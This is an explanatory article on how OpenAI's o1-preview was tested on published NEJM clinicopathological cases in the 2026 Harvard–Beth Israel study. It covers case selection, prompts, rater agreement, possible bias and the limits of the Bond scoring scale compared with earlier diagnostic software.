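# OpenAI's o1-preview on published clinicopathological cases: the diagnostic test in the 2026 Harvard–Beth Israel study in Science

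## What are clinicopathological cases, and why are computers tested on them?

A clinicopathological conference, or CPC, is a teaching exercise based on a real patient's case. An expert physician who had no part in the patient's care reasons from the symptoms and early test results to a diagnosis, and the hospital's doctors then reveal what the patient had. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston has held these conferences for more than a century, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes them as the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital. Researchers have used the series for decades to test diagnostic software because the cases are hard to diagnose and each has a confirmed answer.

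Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI's o1 series in six medical reasoning experiments, which *Science* published on 30 April 2026 as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Five experiments used written cases, and the last used the records of emergency-room patients. The first was the CPC test, in which o1-preview, an early version of o1, proposed diagnoses for 143 published cases. In a subset of 70 cases, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the exact diagnosis or a very close one 88.6% of the time, which is the figure people usually quote from the test.

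Doctors call such a list a differential diagnosis. It contains the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. For a patient with chest pain, it might include heart disease, a blood clot in the lung and a problem in the esophagus. The list guides doctors' choice of the next test and helps them avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, the protocol of an emergency-department trial, cites research in which misdiagnosis was most common when physicians had never considered the right diagnosis. Those physicians tried to explain away evidence that did not fit. A list that ranks the true disease fourth is therefore still useful, though less so than one that ranks it first.

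### The parts of a published case

A published case begins with a section headed "Presentation of Case," in which the patient's doctors describe the history, the physical examination and the first laboratory and imaging results. The events usually span weeks or months. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025) turned the NEJM series into a large set of test questions for AI. They divided 377 recent presentations into separate episodes, such as three months of illness at home before admission, and found about eight per case.

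The next section, "Differential Diagnosis," comes from an invited expert called the discussant. Caruso's Harvard Medical School article, *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, describes how the discussant explains the reasoning step by step to a room of colleagues at the conference before identifying the most likely diagnosis. The case then reports the follow-up tests, including the decisive one, and ends with the final diagnosis. In the early years the decisive test was an autopsy, because nothing else could confirm the diagnosis. According to the hospital's Russell Museum (2025), surgical biopsies later took over much of that role, followed by cultures, genetic tests and better imaging.

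In one difficult case that the museum retells, an accurate test result led doctors to the wrong diagnosis. A 76-year-old woman had abdominal pain, constipation, weight loss and disorientation. Her urine contained high levels of porphyrins, substances the body makes on the way to producing hemoglobin. This and other results suggested acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disease. Her doctors treated her for it for four days before realizing that the same symptoms could mean lead poisoning. Her daughter in India had been supplying her with dietary supplements, probably including traditional medicines of a kind that often contains lead, and a blood test found more than 20 times the normal level of lead.

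Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the *Science* study, told reporters that the cases are "full of either arcane or distracting matter" and span many areas of medicine, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*. They are hard partly because the series' editor picks them, about forty a year, for what they can teach physicians of every specialty. One recent patient was a college student who had taken up taxidermy and developed an uncommon skin infection that left his hand painful and swollen. Another was an 18-year-old professional athlete whose pain doctors at three hospitals could not explain. He had swallowed a toothpick with a sandwich, and it had pierced his colon and opened a passage into an artery. Buckley and colleagues describe the series as tilted toward rare diseases and unusual forms of common ones, so its cases differ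 greatly from a random week of hospital admissions.

In another respect, the cases are easier than practice, because physicians have already gathered the relevant facts and written them up in order. The text even records normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, which a doctor at the bedside would have to think to check. When Buckley and colleagues deleted the normal findings, the share of cases in which a model ranked the right diagnosis first fell by only about 2 to 3% on average, so these findings help the models only a little. The accumulated case history matters far more. Given only the first episode of each case, o3, a later OpenAI model, included the right diagnosis on its list 27% of the time; by the fifth episode, its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher.

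Some Case Records pose no diagnostic puzzle. By 2002, better laboratory tests and imaging had made truly puzzling cases scarcer, and the editor at the time, Nancy Lee Harris, added cases about treatment, in which the discussant knows the diagnosis from the start. These are a small minority. Of the 409 cases the journal published between January 2015 and February 2025, 377 have a "Differential Diagnosis" section. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used that section as the criterion for choosing the 143 cases in the *Science* study, according to its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

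The conferences began as a way to teach medical students, not as an examination. Richard Cabot, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, wanted students to discuss real patients instead of sitting through four-hour lectures. In 1910 he and the pathologist James Homer Wright began presenting the cases of patients who had died. Each Thursday at noon, an expert answered questions about his method, offered a diagnosis and then heard the autopsy result. Students were meant to learn from the expert's mistakes too. Once, a student asked Cabot whether he had considered rheumatic pneumonia; Cabot said he had never thought of it, and the autopsy proved the student right. The cases moved into the journal that became the NEJM in 1923, and Buckley and colleagues count 7,102 of them up to February 2025. A later editor, Benjamin Castleman, wrote in 1960 that the correct diagnosis mattered less than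 presenting "a logical and instructive analysis," according to the hospital's *History of the MGH Case Records*. Most tests of computers on these cases have scored only whether the diagnosis was correct.

### Sixty years of diagnostic software

Brodeur and colleagues trace the practice to 1959, when Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted argued in *Science* that researchers should judge diagnostic computing systems on clinical cases. The NEJM series became the usual source of cases. According to the study, researchers have tested every type of diagnostic program since then on the series, from simple probability calculators through rule-based systems to symptom checkers that accept ordinary language.

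Internist-1, which a group at the University of Pittsburgh built in the 1970s, is an early and unusually well-documented example. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a knowledge base of more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 possible findings. For each disease, the builders listed the findings that can occur in it and used their judgment to give each finding two numbers, one for how strongly it suggests the disease and one for how often patients with the disease have it. A third number rated how important it is to explain the finding in any patient who has it.

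To run a case, a user typed in the patient's findings from the program's fixed vocabulary. The program gave each candidate disease points for the findings the disease could explain, from 1 point for a nonspecific finding to 80 for a finding that points to that disease alone. It subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings the disease left unexplained. The program then compared the leading disease with its competitors, the other diseases that accounted for the same findings. If the leader was at least 90 points ahead, the program recorded it as a diagnosis, set aside the findings it explained and repeated the process on the rest. If not, the program prompted the user for more information. When no useful questions remained, it printed the unresolved candidates in order of score.

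Miller and colleagues tested Internist-1 on CPCs because the cases were difficult and contained enough detail for a computer to work on. They used cases from 1969, a year they had not drawn on while building the program. Of the 42 cases they reviewed, they kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all already in the knowledge base. Of the 43 major diagnoses in those cases, Internist-1 got 25 right, the treating clinicians 28, and the discussants 35.

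Under the strict scoring, a diagnosis counted only if the program gave it as a definite conclusion or ranked it first. But the test included only diseases the program covered, which made it easier. Miller and colleagues wrote that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that CPCs are the wrong way to validate a program for use with patients.

Later programs of this kind are called differential-diagnosis generators. A user enters at least two facts about a patient, and the software returns a list of conditions. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies of such tools, including DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Isabel. On average, the list included the right diagnosis in 70% of cases, though individual results ranged from 25% to 98%. The cases came from many sources and were often easier than CPCs,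 and accuracy was lower for more complex cases.

The 70% also depends on a much looser standard than the one Miller and colleagues applied, since a hit meant the right disease appeared anywhere on the list. The lists were long, averaging 48.5 diagnoses for QMR in one study and more than 40 for Meditel in two others. In the two studies that reported first place separately, the right diagnosis came first in 28% and 23% of cases. A list of fifty diseases gives a busy doctor limited help, and Riches and colleagues worry that such lists add to uncertainty.

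*Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct precursor of the language-model tests. It compared Isabel, a commercial product, with Memem7, a program that two of its authors had developed, on cases that included 50 reports from the NEJM. Isabel found the published diagnosis in 34 of the 50 (68%) and Memem7 in 28 (56%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only Isabel's first ten suggestions counted, while Memem7's list had no fixed length. Two of the paper's authors, physicians without special expertise in the cases, also tried the 50 and got 14 right (28%). Their score is a weak human baseline, especially since one of them was a developer of Memem7.

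One author first reduced each published case to search terms, a little over seven on average, and both programs worked from those terms. The terms for one case included headache, cognitive changes, chest pain, weight loss and the fact that the patient was a veteran. Both programs missed the correct diagnosis, post-traumatic stress, and Isabel's first suggestion was a lung tumor. A person had therefore already done part of the diagnostic work by deciding which facts mattered, and had discarded most of the text. For this reason alone, scores from the older generators are not directly comparable with scores from language models, even when the cases come from the same journal.

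### Language models and o1-preview

A large language model is a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict how a passage continues. After further training, it can answer questions in ordinary prose, and nobody needs to pick out keywords for it. *Harnessing the open access version of ChatGPT for enhanced clinical opinions* tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 40 Case Records from 2022. The model was given all the text before the "Differential Diagnosis" heading, without the figures, and asked for a differential diagnosis. Its list included the final diagnosis in 17 cases (42.5%). When asked to narrow the list to the single most likely condition, it was right in 11.

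That percentage is worse than Isabel's, but ChatGPT's lists were short, averaging about seven diagnoses, and no one had prepared the input. GPT-4, the stronger model that OpenAI released in 2023, found the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of 70 cases, though this is a more generous count. GPT-4 became the baseline for o1-preview.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Harvard Magazine calls it the company's first model capable of step-by-step reasoning, although GPT-4 could already work through a problem in steps when asked, often with better results. OpenAI trained o1-preview to do this by default. Before answering, it produces a long stretch of intermediate reasoning, in which it can try an explanation, check it against the facts and drop it. That suits a CPC, where the first plausible explanation is often wrong. The full o1 model followed in December 2024, and OpenAI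 has since replaced both with newer models.

A language model may also have been trained on the cases used to test it. Each model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developers added no more text to its main training data. The cutoff for o1-preview is October 2023, and the 143 cases appeared between 2021 and September 2024, so most were published, with their answers, before the cutoff. The Case Records are also widely read. Proto (2022), the hospital's magazine, reports that they had more than a million views in 2020. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which cases they had used for Internist-1 and could test it on a year they had not used. OpenAI has not published a list of o1-preview's training data, so outside researchers can only compare its results on cases from before and after the cutoff.

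## What was o1-preview given, and who marked its answers?

Brodeur and colleagues used all 143 Case Records from 2021 to September 2024 that had a "Differential Diagnosis" section. This rule left little room for picking cases that suited the model. They also reported results on three smaller, overlapping sets, and the percentages are easy to mix up.

The 88.6% figure comes from 70 cases from 2021 and 2022 that Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman (2023) had given to GPT-4 in *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge*. They began with 80 cases and dropped four that posed no diagnostic puzzle and six that were too long for a single GPT-4 chat. The comparison between the two models therefore leaves out some of the longest cases from those years. Those six are probably among the 143 cases given to o1-preview, since the rule for selecting them had no length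 limit.

A second set, of 101 cases, is used to compare o1-preview with physicians, who had worked through the same cases in an earlier study. The third set has 136 cases and concerns which test to order next. It leaves out seven of the 143 because asking for a next test made no sense in them.

### The prompt and the case text

The study adapted its instructions for o1-preview from those Kanjee and colleagues had written for GPT-4. They had developed their prompt by trial and error on the first seven case conferences of 2023, which were outside their own test set. It explained how a conference works and asked for a list of diagnoses ranked by probability. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, by Reese, Danis and colleagues, reused the prompt and quotes parts of it. The prompt first tells the model that the experiment compares its diagnoses with those of human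 experts. It then asks for the correct answer, "not a broad category of answers," and says the model need not explain its reasoning.

The seven practice cases fall within the period of the o1-preview study, so some or all of them are probably among its 143 cases, making up at most 5% of the set. The wording was tuned to GPT-4, not o1-preview, so any advantage from this is likely to be tiny.

The researchers used o1-preview through OpenAI's programming interface, which lets software send text to a model and collect the reply. For each case, the model returned a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers then asked in the same conversation: "What diagnostic tests would you order next given this differential?" The model therefore chose tests based on its own list, whether or not that list was correct.

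One sample answer in the preprint concerns a patient with anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease that can affect the skin, muscles and lungs. o1-preview named it as the most likely diagnosis and ranked seven alternatives below it, including lupus and the fungal infection coccidioidomycosis. GPT-4 had put the fungal infection first and left dermatomyositis off its list of ten. Brodeur and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the newer model's successes, so it shows the form of the answers but not their usual quality.

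A published case moves step by step toward its answer, so where the text stops matters a good deal. Kanjee and colleagues copied each case up to the discussant's first response, which includes more than the opening history. In one 2022 case, for example, a first doctor describes a 48-year-old woman with lesions in her lungs and liver, and a second then reports what the chest X-ray showed.

Reese and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the first doctor's section. Its list contained the right diagnosis in 29 of 75 cases (39%), compared with 45 of 70 (64%) in the study by Kanjee and colleagues. The shorter text is one likely reason, but different people also marked the answers, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4. The version alone can make a large difference. When Reese and colleagues repeated their test on a newer GPT-4 less than two months later, it found the right diagnosis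 in fewer than 20 of the 75 cases.

In the preprint's methods section, Brodeur and colleagues do not say where they cut off the text of each case or whether they included the tables and image captions. They most likely stopped where Kanjee and colleagues had, before the discussant begins, because they adapted the 2023 prompt and compared the two models case by case.

They do describe the whole study as a test of text alone, so o1-preview did not see the scans or microscope slides, though it could read a radiologist's account of a scan in the running text. Leaving out the tables would make a case harder, since they often hold laboratory results, while including captions that named an abnormality could make it easier. Kanjee and colleagues acknowledge that their own procedure kept important information from GPT-4 in some cases and probably lowered its score. If o1-preview received some of that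 information, part of its lead over GPT-4 would come from the input rather than better reasoning.

The prompt explicitly set no limit on the number of diagnoses o1-preview could list, according to *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by allenlimd, a critic of the study. *Can ChatGPT Solve the Tough Cases?* (Walsh-Blackmore, 2023) reports the same of the GPT-4 study. Neither model's lists came close to the forty or fifty diseases that some older generators gave. GPT-4 averaged nine diagnoses. The three o1-preview lists in the preprint have seven, eight and seven, while GPT-4's lists for the same cases have nine, ten and nine. Three hand-picked examples cannot establish an average, but they don't suggest that o1-preview did better than GPT-4 by writing longer lists. In the emergency-room experiment, the researchers limited both models and doctors to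 five diagnoses.

### The raters and how far they agreed

Two of the study's authors, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, marked the answers. Both are internal medicine physicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Working independently, they compared each list with the published diagnosis and gave it a Bond score from 0, if nothing on the list was close, to 5, if the list contained the exact diagnosis. They gave each test plan 2 points if it was nearly identical to what the hospital's doctors did, 1 if it was different but helpful, and 0 if it was unhelpful.

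Kanjee and Rodman gave the same Bond score in 120 of the 143 cases (84%) and settled the other 23 by discussion. In three of the study's other experiments, a third physician, Peter Brodeur, resolved such disagreements. The CPC test had no third physician to correct for it if one of the two was more persuasive or more lenient.

Raw agreement can flatter a pair of raters. If most lists deserve a 5, two people who handed out 5s without reading anything would still agree much of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

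κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each score. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For the CPC test, pₒ is 120/143, or 0.84. The list's final score was 5 in 78.3% of cases, which gives a rough idea of pₑ. Two raters giving 5s at random at that rate would both give one in about 61% of cases (0.783 × 0.783), and chance matches on the lower scores bring the total to about 64%. This makes κ about (0.84 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.56.

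Brodeur and colleagues report a linear-weighted κ of 0.66, which they call substantial agreement. Linear weighting counts each disagreement in proportion to its size, so a score of 5 against a 4 lowers κ much less than a 5 against a 0. The simple calculation ignores these weights, so it is only approximate. The weighted figure is higher, which suggests that most of the 23 disagreements were small.

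Kanjee and Rodman agreed on 113 of 130 test plans (87%), yet κ was only 0.26. Nearly nine in ten plans ended up with the top mark, and at that rate two raters would agree about 78% of the time by chance. That leaves so little room for agreement above chance that a small number of disagreements lowers κ sharply. The low κ is therefore weak evidence of careless marking, but the 87% is also less reassuring than it looks.

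Two other physicians used the Bond scale in the emergency-room experiment and agreed less often, on 496 of 911 lists (54%, κ = 0.51). The scale may be easier to apply to a published case with a well-defined answer than to an ordinary hospital record.

### What the raters knew

Researchers often hide the source of an answer from the people marking it, which is called blinding. In the main text of both the article and the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe blinding only for the emergency-room experiment, where two raters marked lists from two models and two doctors without knowing the source of each list. The blinding worked well. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or an AI, one rater answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

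The comparison scores in the CPC test all came from earlier studies, so there were no doctors' lists to mix with o1-preview's. Kanjee and Rodman therefore probably knew that every list they marked was o1-preview's. Hiding this would have meant marking GPT-4's old lists again alongside the new ones. Both sets would first have needed the same format, because the published o1-preview lists open with a headed "most likely diagnosis" and the GPT-4 lists do not.

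A rater who expects a new model to do well may score it generously. This matters little when the list plainly contains the answer, but many cases need some judgment. The final diagnosis for the woman with lung and liver lesions was Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in organs. o1-preview proposed the pulmonary form "with Extrapulmonary Involvement," without naming the liver, and received a 5. That seems fair, though a stricter rater could have given it a 4.

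The 88.6% figure would not change in that example, because it counts 4s and 5s alike. It depends on the line between a 4, for a very close diagnosis, and a 3, for one that is related and might have helped. Each of the 70 cases counts for 1.4 percentage points, and o1-preview scored a 4 or 5 on 11 more cases than GPT-4 did. Occasional generous marks could narrow that lead, but only a consistent bias in o1-preview's favor could erase it. The published agreement figures cannot rule out such a bias, because κ measures whether two raters agree, and raters who share a bias can still agree closely.

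Both men had also worked on the GPT-4 study. Kanjee and Byron Crowe marked GPT-4's lists in 2023, agreeing on 46 of 70 (66%, κ = 0.57), and Rodman settled their disagreements. Using some of the same people made it more likely that the scale was applied the same way both times, but they already knew how GPT-4 had done when they marked o1-preview's lists. A fresh marking of both sets of lists, by physicians who did not know which model had written which, would have avoided both inconsistent marking and this possible bias.

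The authors declared interests that could bias them in different directions. Rodman is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, while Eric Horvitz works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Kanjee receives royalties from two medical publishers, Oakstone and Wolters Kluwer, and Raja-Elie Abdulnour works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, which owns the NEJM. Two others declared interests less related to the subject. Jonathan Chen listed a company he co-founded, expert-witness work and speaking fees, and Andrew Olson listed his spouse's job at Exact Sciences, which makes cancer tests. The US National Institutes of Health, universities and foundations funded the study, and none of the funders was an AI company.

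### From "superhuman" to "performance"

The study first appeared in December 2024 as a preprint, posted online before journal review. Its title included the word "superhuman," and in the June 2025 version, Brodeur and colleagues still described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment." Their own results did not support such a broad claim. On six diagnostic cases that had never been made public, o1-preview's lead over doctors was not statistically significant. It was also not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss.

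Brodeur and colleagues submitted the paper to *Science* on 2 June 2025, and the journal accepted it on 23 February 2026. By then the word "superhuman" no longer appeared in the title or text. They wrote instead that the model "outperformed physician baselines," and they listed the two weaker results among the study's limitations. They added a warning that tidy teaching cases may overstate how well a model would do with messy clinical data.

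Unlike the June 2025 preprint, the journal article includes the comparison with doctors on 101 CPCs. It also has 76 emergency-room cases instead of 79. The main CPC results, including the 88.6%, are the same in both versions.

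## What did the scoring reward?

The Bond score rates how close a list of diagnoses comes to the true one. It dates from *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (2012), a comparison of older diagnostic software by Bond, Schwartz and colleagues. They identified 23 programs and tested the four that met their requirements, using 20 cases from the NEJM and a self-assessment program for doctors. Isabel and DXplain tied for the best average score, 3.45, while Diagnosis Pro averaged 2.65 and PEPID 1.70. The scale suits this kind of software, which is meant to remind doctors of diseases they may have overlooked and leave the choice to them.

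Kanjee and colleagues applied the scale to GPT-4 in 2023 and published an example of each score:

| Score | What the list contains | True diagnosis | GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Brain inflammation due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease, ranked first of ten |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | Inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) due to *Listeria* bacteria | Lyme disease of the heart first, then several other forms of myocarditis, but no *Listeria* |
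| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* | Streptococcal skin infection first, then infections with several other bacteria |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help | Brain inflammation linked to protein deposits in the blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis first, then other brain diseases |
| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA-5 dermatomyositis | The fungal infection coccidioidomycosis first, then nine other diseases |

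The Bond scale has no score of 1. The abstract of the 2012 paper describes scores from one to five, but PEPID's scores varied more around their low average than a minimum of 1 would allow, so some of its cases almost certainly scored 0. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), who tested a Google model in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, numbered the lowest level 1. Average Bond scores from different studies are therefore not strictly comparable. The exact-or-very-close rate avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a list scored at least 4. GPT-4's rate of 72.9% represents 51 of 70 lists, of which 45 included the exact diagnosis and six included a very close one.

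### Two worked examples

The *Erysipelothrix* infection was case 36-2021. GPT-4 twice mentioned exposure to animals in its list, so the patient was probably the student taxidermist described earlier. o1-preview ranked anthrax of the skin as the most likely of seven diagnoses, tularemia (which people also catch from animals) second, and *Erysipelothrix* third. It scored 5.

Brodeur and colleagues present this as a case that o1-preview diagnosed correctly and GPT-4 could not solve. Both models got it wrong by top-1 accuracy. By the exact-or-very-close rate, GPT-4's score of 3 counts as a failure and o1-preview's 5 counts as a success, so the case contributes to the gap between 72.9% and 88.6%. o1-preview's list was clearly better, since a doctor who read it could have asked the laboratory to look for the right bacterium, though a doctor who trusted its first diagnosis would have started by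 preparing for anthrax.

Other scoring rules would have distinguished first place from third. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support*, which compared the program Doknosis with Isabel and DXplain, gave 3 points if the right diagnosis came first, 2 if it was elsewhere in the top ten and 1 if it was in the top twenty. Under this rule, o1-preview would have earned 2 out of 3 points for the *Erysipelothrix* case.

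In the *Listeria* case, GPT-4 listed possible inflammation of the heart muscle and many potential causes, including Lyme disease, viruses, parasites, drugs and autoimmune disease. None of its ten entries named *Listeria*. The list scored 4 and counts as a success in the 72.9%. The omission could have mattered a great deal to the patient, because ceftriaxone, the usual antibiotic for severe Lyme disease of the heart, does not work against *Listeria*.

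It is hard to see why this list earned a 4 when GPT-4's *Erysipelothrix* list earned a 3. In both cases, the model identified the affected part of the body and suggested infection, but named the wrong microbes. The raters may have felt that myocarditis was the harder part of the *Listeria* case, whereas the other patient's skin infection was obvious. That is a reasonable view, but it means that one near miss counted as a success and a similar one as a failure.

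In the example that scored 2, GPT-4's first guess of autoimmune encephalitis was wrong but might have led to roughly the right treatment, because doctors usually treat both that condition and the disease the patient actually had with steroids. The Bond score doesn't account for this, since it measures how close a guess is to the diagnosis.

Research teams also differ over how complete an answer must be. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, Chan, Xu and Lv (2025) did not count an answer as correct in two cases where a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave only one of the patient's two diagnoses. Kanjee and Rodman were more lenient with o1-preview, giving its answer on Langerhans-cell histiocytosis a 5 even though it did not name the liver. McDuff and colleagues used an automated method to re-mark GPT-4's lists for the same 70 cases and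 got different figures from the 2023 study. They think this is probably because of disagreement over whether a diagnosis is specific enough to count.

### What the score leaves out

Each level describes the best thing the list contains, so the closest entry determines the score:

Bond score = the highest value of c(d) among all diagnoses d on the list

Here c(d) is how close a single diagnosis is to the true one, scored 0, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Only the highest value counts, so the other diagnoses and their order don't affect the score.

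A right diagnosis in tenth place therefore scores the same as one in first. GPT-4 included the right diagnosis on 45 lists, at an average rank of 2.5, and ranked it first on 27 of them. On the other 18, its average rank must have been about fifth, yet all of these lists scored 5.

Adding a diagnosis to the list can raise the score but never lower it, even if the diagnosis is wrong and would send a patient for a risky biopsy. A list of every known disease would score 5 on every case. A list also loses no marks for leaving out a dangerous disease that doctors would need to rule out, as long as the patient turned out to have something else.

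The score also doesn't reflect how confident the model was. GPT-4's list for the *Erysipelothrix* case ends with a skin infection linked to Lyme disease, marked "unlikely due to rapid onset and severity." The list would still have scored 5 if that had been the correct diagnosis.

The study measured some of these things in other experiments, with other cases. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview's lists contained a median of 92% of the diagnoses that physicians had marked as too dangerous to miss, which was not significantly better than the doctors' lists. On 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages, two physicians rated the written reasoning on a 10-point scale, and 78 of o1-preview's 80 answers got full marks. Nobody marked the reasoning in the CPC test, so a careful deduction, a lucky guess and a case remembered from training would all score 5 if the right diagnosis was on the list.

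Top-1 accuracy is stricter because it counts only the first diagnosis on the list. Kanjee and colleagues chose it in advance as the main measure for their GPT-4 study, with the Bond score as a secondary one. Brodeur and colleagues made the Bond score one of their two main measures for the CPC test and also report top-1 accuracy. The comparison people usually quote, 88.6% against 72.9%, therefore uses a measure that was secondary in the earlier study. But top-1 accuracy gives a list with the correct diagnosis in second place the same score as a list that omits it.

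McDuff and colleagues added two ratings that cover more of the list. They tested AMIE, a Google model specialized for medical diagnosis, on 302 CPCs. For each case, a specialist in the relevant field read the full report, wrote a list of diagnoses, and then rated the lists from AMIE and the doctors without knowing where each came from. The specialist scored appropriateness from 1 to 5 and comprehensiveness from 1, for a list that lacked major candidates, to 4, for one that contained every reasonable candidate.

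Padding a list with far-fetched diseases could lower its appropriateness rating while leaving its Bond score at 5. AMIE's lists of ten diagnoses averaged 4.34 for appropriateness, compared with 3.74 for the usually shorter lists of unaided doctors, so the specialists evidently did not regard the extra entries as padding. However, both ratings depend on one specialist's judgment per case, and Brodeur and colleagues used neither for o1-preview.

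### The objection that the scores reward long answers

In a Substack post, the critic allenlimd argues that several of the study's scoring rules reward listing many possibilities more than they reward reasoning. According to the post, *Science* has published the argument as an eLetter, an online comment attached to the article.

The letter mainly criticizes a claim that AI beat doctors by 89% to 34%. The 89% comes from five cases about managing a patient's care, not from the CPC test, where the figure was 88.6%. One question in those five cases was about which tests to order for unexplained weight loss. Its marking scheme spread 19 points over 22 items, with no deductions for unnecessary tests. Ordering a CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earned one point, as did checking whether the patient had enough to eat. A long answer could earn points that a doctor's short answer missed, even if the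 doctor's reasoning was better.

allenlimd extends the objection to the CPC test, where the right diagnosis earned full credit anywhere on a list of unlimited length. On the 101 cases that doctors had also attempted, o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. The letter attributes the 15-point gap to enumeration.

The gap is wider on the full set of 143 cases, where the model ranked the right diagnosis first in 52% and included it anywhere in its list in 78.3%. The two top-1 figures probably come from different marking. If the marking had been the same, o1-preview would have ranked the right diagnosis first in only seven or eight of the other 42 cases.

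If a doctor or model lists the right diagnosis more often than it ranks it first, that is weak evidence of padding, because anyone who is unsure will sometimes rank the right answer lower. The unaided doctors in the AMIE study ranked the right diagnosis first in 15.9% of cases and included it anywhere on the list in 33.6%, so in more than half of the cases where they listed it, it was below first place. For o1-preview, that share was about a third on the 143 cases and less than a fifth on the 101.

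The letter also claims that o1-preview's advantage was largest on the management cases, where the scoring most favored long answers, and small or absent where the measure called for focused judgment. Two of the letter's examples fit this pattern poorly. The measure of dangerous diagnoses counts how many of them a list includes, so it also rewards long lists, yet o1-preview had no significant advantage on it. On the six unpublished diagnostic cases, where answers were limited to three candidate diagnoses and three next steps, o1-preview scored an estimated 20 percentage points higher than doctors using conventional resources (95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41 points). Six cases are too few to establish an advantage of that size, but the result doesn't suggest that the advantage disappears when answers are short.

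The objection is stronger against the scoring of test plans. In one case, which turned out to be Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and received 1 point out of 2. It lost a point because the plan did not match what the hospital's doctors had done, and it was not penalized for the extra tests. But a long list did not guarantee credit. In another case, o1-preview listed 20 tests but left out the decisive one, a blood ammonia level, and scored 0.

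#### Did list length make the difference?

In Chan and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1 listed an average of 11.9 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 listed 9.0, but DeepSeek-R1 included the right one in 48% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. The longer lists clearly did not make up for whatever DeepSeek-R1 lacked. However, the two models worked on largely different cases and different people marked their lists, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much length helps a given model. Both models had an average Bond score of 4.2 despite the 16-point difference in exact inclusion. DeepSeek-R1 must have received more credit for near misses, a difference that the average scores do not show.

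A better test is to shorten a model's lists and mark them again. McDuff and colleagues did this with AMIE because it always gave ten diagnoses, while the doctors typically gave six. For each case, they counted only as many of AMIE's diagnoses as the doctor had supplied. AMIE's accuracy was 59.4%, essentially the same as the 59.1% for its full lists and still far above the unaided doctors' 33.6%. This is the strongest evidence that long lists don't explain AI's lead over doctors on CPCs, though it concerns AMIE rather than o1-preview.

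Lists of the same length can also differ in quality. UCSF CODEX's *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* summarizes a study that compared the top 25 diagnoses from DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini on 36 unpublished cases. DXplain listed the right diagnosis more often than either language model, but it missed the diagnosis in nine cases, six of which the language models got right.

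In the emergency-room experiment, the full o1 model's lists scored 4 or 5 in 67.1% of cases when patients first arrived, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. The letter describes these figures as the share of cases in which the right diagnosis was listed first, but they are Bond scores, which do not depend on rank. As allenlimd notes, o1's lead over the better doctor was no longer statistically significant by the time of admission. Still, longer lists do not explain o1's lead on arrival, because the experiment limited lists to five diagnoses.

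Listing many diagnoses is also unlikely to explain o1-preview's lead over GPT-4, because GPT-4's lists were longer in all three published examples. The objection is more useful as a warning against reading 88.6% as the rate at which o1-preview made the right diagnosis. A reader who does so will overestimate how often a doctor could rely on the model's first answer.

### The case for giving credit anywhere on the list

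According to *Effects of a computerised diagnostic decision support tool on diagnostic quality*, emergency doctors cannot be expected to recall, or even know, every disease that fits a patient's symptoms. A list of possible diagnoses can supply the one a doctor missed, even if it is ranked third or seventh.

The AMIE study offers some direct evidence. Doctors first wrote a list of possible diagnoses unaided and then revised it with help. The right diagnosis appeared only after revision in 73 of the 302 cases with AMIE, but in only 37 with internet search and other standard resources. Doctors also dropped a correct diagnosis from their lists in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 with search.

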